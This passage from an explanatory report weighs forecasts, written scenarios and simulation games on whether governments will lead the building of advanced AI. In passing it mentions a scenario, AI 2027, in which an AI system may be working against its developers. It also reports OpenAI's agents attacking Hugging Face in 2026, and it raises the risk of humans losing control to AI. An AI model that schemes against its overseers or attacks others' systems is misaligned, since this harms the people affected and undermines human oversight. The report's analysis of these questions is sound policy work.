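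His reasons are largely practical. Company law, stock exchanges and the AI companies already exist, whereas a new public project would need a budget, staff and, if several countries took part, a treaty. The companies would keep their teams together and have less reason to resist. Foreign shareholders would also gain if the project succeeded, so their governments would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Foreign investment was already happening in 2026, when an Abu Dhabi fund invested in Anthropic before the company went public.

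A share entitles its owner to some of the profits but rarely to much influence. People who are too poor to invest would get nothing unless their governments bought shares for them. A harder problem is that the host government can cut off foreign shareholders. The US government's order of 12 June cut off every foreigner from Anthropic's best models in a single evening, whatever shares they owned. Foreign investors could rely on their shares only if the host government credibly promised not to seize the system or keep its benefits at home, and such a promise may take as long to negotiate as the treaty Bostrom hopes to avoid.

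His argument is also weaker if advanced AI arrives later. If a trustworthy public project takes ten years to set up, it would not be ready by 2027, but it would be a real alternative to the companies by the late 2030s.

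## Forecasts, written scenarios and simulation games

No government had built a frontier model of its own by December 2026, so there is no track record for calculating how likely one is to do so. The available answers come from people making forecasts, writing detailed scenarios or playing simulation games, and they range from about one in ten to near certainty. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments need years to prepare or will act quickly once AI frightens them.

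### The 2025 forecasting workshop

For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants and invited 26. The 11 who took part were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two large AI companies.

The online workshop lasted three hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which collects expert judgements without forcing experts to agree. Participants first gave estimates and reasons privately. They then read each other's responses, which were labelled with pseudonyms, and looked at the data on 35 earlier American innovations. After arguing about their differences, they gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged.

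For the main question, the forecasters and policy experts estimated the chance that a US-government-led project would build and acquire AIR-10, assuming that somebody first develops it in the United States by the end of 2035. The average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

Each participant also gave a 90% interval for the probability that a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information would assign. These intervals averaged 11–61%, so participants thought better information could change their estimates a great deal.

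The workshop hardly changed the participants' estimates. Their initial estimates account for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates after seeing the historical cases, but the final average was still far below the 59% that results from weighting the five reference classes of those cases equally. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than replace them, and one doubted that it would pay the cost of competing with them.

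The 34% consists of five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Form | Chance | An argument for it | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner and may need little new money | Rival companies may work badly together |
| Single private contractor | 9% | The company would gain funding and perhaps legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
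| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private research and hire the staff | These laboratories are far behind industry |
| Nationalisation partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Officials may not recognise the decisive training run until it is over |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | It would be a quick response to a military rival's advance | Companies want to build AIR-10 anyway |

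Consortia and contractors make up 23 of the 34 percentage points, so the companies' researchers would probably still do much of the work in most cases where the state leads. The participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, which implies about a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project overall. National security would be the main reason to start one, and the Defense Department has the largest budget. However, one participant pointed out that a military project might have to exclude foreign researchers, on whom the leading companies rely.

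There is little evidence about how accurate such panels are over a decade. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite two studies of the Delphi method, from which the IDEA protocol derives, and one study of long-range forecasting. The forecasting study covered only things that change slowly, unlike AI policy. The 34% is a careful summary of what eleven informed people believed in 2025, and a different eleven might have given a noticeably different figure.

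### How much time the state would have

Four participants argued that AIR-10 could arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had adopted any plan to build it. An early arrival would practically rule out an in-house project and leave the government dependent on companies. Even a consortium, the participants' favourite, might take too long to organise, because several competitors would have to combine. A contract with one company might then be the simplest option.

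This is an argument about timing, but the participants answered only one question with one deadline, so they gave no probabilities by date. The organisers chose 2035 because nearer scenarios are more useful to today's policymakers and because a world very different from the present one is harder to forecast.

As a result, the 34% mixes arrivals in 2027 with arrivals in 2035, in proportions that each participant chose privately. Two participants might agree that the government has a 15% chance of leading if AIR-10 arrives in 2027 and a 45% chance if it arrives in 2035. If one expects it in 2027 and the other in 2035, the first will answer close to 15% and the second close to 45%, even though they disagree only about the arrival date. The workshop therefore supports the claim that a later arrival favours the state, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

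The state may also need less time than these participants assumed. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post written for people who work on AI safety, points out that officials could start without a law or a budget. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A few officials could visit each leading laboratory, ask to follow its progress informally and mention the laws on exporting military technology. They could then tighten their control as AGI came closer. National security staff might start this well before politicians took an interest.

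The post's author claims no legal expertise and based the view that existing laws are sufficient partly on answers from two chatbots. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is better evidence, since it took effect within days and needed no new legislation. But under the workshop's definition, officials who can monitor a laboratory would still have to gain the power to start and stop training, and then obtain the model. The author also reports meeting people who are certain the government will intervene in time, and others who are equally certain it won't.

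### What the Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability forecasts, gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first transformative AI when Anderson-Samways and Delaney consulted it in 2025. In July 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) were 76% for a for-profit company, 15% for a government project, 5% each for non-profits and the open-source community, and 4% for a university. These shares add up to more than 100%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

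The most recent comparable forecast is about the first AGI rather than transformative AI. In 2026, Metaculus users gave a government project an 11% chance of developing it and a for-profit company 87%. In an earlier reading of Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), a government project had a 10% chance. The users' estimate has barely changed, and it remains below the 13% cited in the workshop report despite a year of unusually active government.

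Their forecast of when AGI will arrive has changed much more. In 2025, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in February 2033, but a 2026 forecast put it in November 2030. If the users believed that governments need years to prepare, moving the date more than two years earlier should have lowered the chance they gave a government project. Perhaps it did, and the government's conduct in 2026 raised it again by a similar amount. A simpler explanation is that many of the people who forecast a government project may never have updated their answers. There were fewer than 100 of them by October 2025, while about 1,900 people have forecast the date.

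The gap between Metaculus's 11% and the workshop's 34% is larger than it looks, because a Chinese government project would count on Metaculus but not in the workshop. That should make the Metaculus figure the higher of the two. The workshop participants did see historical data that favoured the government, and some had worked in government. But they disagreed widely, and the two who ended with the lowest estimates began with intervals of 2–16% and 0–25%, both of which include the Metaculus figure.

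Other Metaculus forecasts suggest that the state might start a project but not finish first. In October 2025, the estimate on *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was November 2027. At the original Manhattan Project's pace, a project launched then would finish in October 2030, only a month before the date Metaculus users later forecast for general AI. Large projects are often delayed, so companies would have a good chance of finishing first. Also in October 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) was a 20% chance that the government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029.

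In October 2025, users gave Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, a 33% chance of developing the first AGI, OpenAI 23% and Anthropic 18%. Only 58 people had answered. These are the three companies that have held first place in Epoch AI's capability scores since mid-2024, so the users seem to have largely assumed that the current leaders will stay ahead. Such forecasts summarise current opinion well, but readers can't tell from them whether that opinion rests on more than the latest rankings.

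### Forethought's estimates for each date

A Forethought note gives separate estimates for each arrival date, which both sets of forecasts lack. The estimates are personal guesses by two people, identified in the note as Mia and Will. Will estimated the chance that the United States, rather than China, wins the race to AGI, and the chance that any country gains a decisive strategic advantage. Mia estimated the chance of a decisive strategic advantage separately for the United States and China.

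| Estimate | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, not China, wins the race (Will) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Some country gains a decisive strategic advantage (Will) | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| The United States gains one (Mia) | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| China gains one (Mia) | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The country that wins the race may not gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals. If an American and a Chinese winner were equally likely to gain one, Will's figures would give the United States an 86% chance of a decisive advantage after an early arrival, 60% after a middle one and 30% after a late one, all within five points of Mia's estimates. The same calculation gives China about 5%, 15% and 30%, and Mia's figures are far higher. Their main disagreement is about the late case, where Mia puts the chance that nobody gains a decisive advantage at only 15% and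 Will puts it at 40%.

Both of them wanted to estimate how good the future would be, for each arrival date of advanced AI, if humans avoided losing control to it. Who would build it was only one input. Mia, for instance, guessed that a dominant United States would have a 22% risk of a coup after an early arrival, and that a dominant China would have about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. Weighting these risks by each country's chance of dominance gives 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. An error of ten points in the chance of American dominance would change the result by only about two points, so they had little reason to refine that estimate.

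They call their simplifying assumptions too strong, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed which arrival date looked best. They also say they had not fully appreciated how much a later arrival helps China until they did the calculation. Because they are colleagues who discuss the same questions, their estimates are not independent. Their numbers are useful for showing how large an effect two people who have thought about the question expect the date to have. Will expects a difference of 45 percentage points between early and late arrival.

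### Combining the estimates

To turn Will's figures into a single forecast, multiply the chance of each arrival date by the American chance at that date and add the results. Someone who gives early, middle and late arrival weights of 60%, 30% and 10% should expect the United States to win with a probability of

0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

With weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, the American chance is 75.5%. These weights are only examples. Moving ten points of probability from early to late arrival lowers the American chance by 4.5 points, so two people who agree on everything about the race itself could still differ by more than ten points because they expect AI at different times.

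With the first set of weights, China's 14% chance of winning consists of 3 percentage points from early arrival, 6 from middle and 5 from late. Late arrival has only a tenth of the weight but accounts for over a third of the Chinese victories. With the second set, it accounts for about three-fifths of them. A planner who ignores the late case because it seems unlikely would miss many of the futures in which China leads.

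The two forecasts can be combined to estimate the chance of a US-government-led project, but the result is unreliable. Will gives the United States 80% in the middle case, and the workshop gave the government 34% if AIR-10 comes from the United States. Multiplying the two gives about 27%, and multiplying the ends of the workshop's interval by 80% gives a range of 9–49%. The estimate also has more serious problems than the width of that range.

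Will's figure is for full automation of AI research, but AIR-10 might arrive while people still do part of the work. If AIR-10 comes first, the government has less time to prepare for it than for full automation.

The dates don't match either. The 80% is for an arrival around 2035, while the 34% covers any arrival up to 2035, including one in 2027. Suppose early arrival is twice as likely as middle arrival, as in the first set of weights. The American chance is then 90%, and the product rises from 27% to 31%. That correction is small, but the error for each date could be larger. Suppose the workshop's 34% was an average of 20% for American arrivals in 2027 and 48% for those in 2035, each equally likely. (These two figures are made up.) Multiplying each by Will's figure for the same date gives 19% for an early arrival and 38% for a middle one, so 27% would be 8 points too high for the first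 and 11 points too low for the second.

The product also leaves out the chance that the Chinese government leads the winning project. If it led half of China's winning projects, the chance that either government led the winning project would rise from 27% to 37% in the middle case. None of the forecasters in the workshop or at Forethought estimated that share.

### Two scenarios of the state stepping in

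A written scenario describes one possible future in detail, including what makes the state act, whereas a forecast reduces many futures to one number. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and wrote that the open question was "not if but when".

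He expects AI to keep improving in large jumps, and scientists, executives and officials to gradually agree that AGI is close. Then something frightening happens, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons, AI hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories. In his forecast, officials start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they need a Manhattan Project. Soon afterwards the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

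Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not soldiers taking over the offices, so it would probably fall under the workshop's consortium or contractor forms. He argues that no start-up can protect a superintelligent model from a determined state, and that voters would not accept a chief executive commanding the most powerful weapon in the world. These are strong reasons to think officials will want control, but weaker evidence that they will get it in time. Aschenbrenner himself expects them to be late and clumsy. He recalls that after Einstein's letter in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding.

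His other example is COVID-19. In February 2020 American officials were still playing down the danger, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. If governments respond to AI this way, the workshop's timing argument is much weaker, because an earlier arrival would also bring forward the alarm and therefore the project.

The outcome then depends on the time between the alarm and AIR-10. Suppose officials become alarmed when the best models are 20 points short of AIR-10 on Epoch AI's capability index. (Nobody knows the real distance.) At the current pace of 14 points a year, they have 17 months. At half that pace they have 34, almost as long as the Manhattan Project took from its launch to the first test. A late arrival helps the state if it comes with slower progress, as Forethought expects, but not if progress stalls for ten years and then a single discovery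 closes the gap in a few months.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, gives the government a smaller and later role. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads throughout. When China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By the autumn, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and a leaked memo reveals that the newest system may be working against its developers. The government then joins a committee that decides whether to continue. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe the result as a close partnership in which the government controls key decisions about training and deployment.

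In Aschenbrenner's account, the state creates a new organisation, ideally before the intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, the state joins an existing company when the explosion is already under way. The company still builds the AI, and the project counts as government-led only if the state can deploy the model as it likes. The *AI 2027* account fits an early arrival better, because it requires no merger, new site or vote in Congress.

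By December 2026, some of what Aschenbrenner described had happened. He expected AI to bring in over $100 billion a year for large technology companies by 2025 or 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone were earning a combined total of at least $118 billion a year, based on recent months. OpenAI's agents had also given a frightening demonstration in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. The companies responded by signing a voluntary accord, but did not merge. His 2028 deadline had not passed, and the trigger he thought especially likely, the exposure of Chinese spies in the laboratories, had not publicly occurred. Still, these events count against his assumption that one alarming event is enough.

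*AI 2027* doesn't have the American government taking its main steps until 2027, but its account of China can already be checked. In the scenario, the Chinese government has brought most of the country's leading AI research into a single effort by mid-2026. In reality, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek were still competing that year. Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027, while the AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040* puts it in 2030 if governments don't delay it. *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay it jointly, but this doesn't mean the group now expects them to do so.

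A detailed scenario helps readers notice missing steps, such as who would have the authority to stop a training run, but it can't show how likely the whole sequence is. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a 33% chance, even though every step seems plausible. Confident predictions can also change what they predict. Anderson-Samways and Delaney worry that talk of an inevitable American project could lead other countries to start their own, which would make the American one more likely.

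### What happens when people play it out

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise whose plot is not decided in advance. Three of the researchers ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among technologies that lead towards radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can keep their choices secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

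Governments tended to react to problems that AI had already caused, and fell further behind as progress accelerated. They usually tried to take control late in the game. Players on the Chinese side often nationalised a company, usually one that had cooperated with them from the start. Players on the American side more often formed a partnership in which the companies kept the final decision about deployment. By the workshop's definition, such a partnership is not a government-led project, because the government cannot freely decide how to use the model. Players on the American side hardly ever used the Defense Production Act, apparently because the companies had become too powerful by then.

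The games also give reason to doubt that one team will build advanced AI first. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn, and teams commonly stole their rivals' research. A team that fell behind sometimes launched an attack to stop the leader. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan. Losing Taiwanese chips slowed American companies but did not stop AI development.

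Earlier, less structured versions of the game included other kinds of players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few useful actions and rarely affected the outcome. This supports the view that a few companies and the two governments that regulate them will decide who builds advanced AI. But because of this finding, the facilitators limited the later games to four teams, so those games can't test that view. In particular, they can't show whether a later arrival would let a start-up overtake the leaders, because no team plays a start-up.

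The rules also shape other results. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, which helps explain why nationalisation was rarer on the American side. The three facilitators had helped design the game and also co-wrote the study. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games and worked partly from memory. Most players came from groups already interested in AI, and about half of the games took place in Britain.

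For these reasons, the share of games that ended in nationalisation is not an estimate of how likely nationalisation is. Games are more useful for finding reactions that a forecaster working alone might miss, such as a trailing government attacking the leader instead of trying to catch up. To measure the effect of the arrival date, the organisers would have to run otherwise identical games, with advanced AI arriving after one or two turns in some and after nine or ten in others, and compare how often governments take control. The 43 games cannot be compared this way because they used largely the same rules and the same path to advanced AI.
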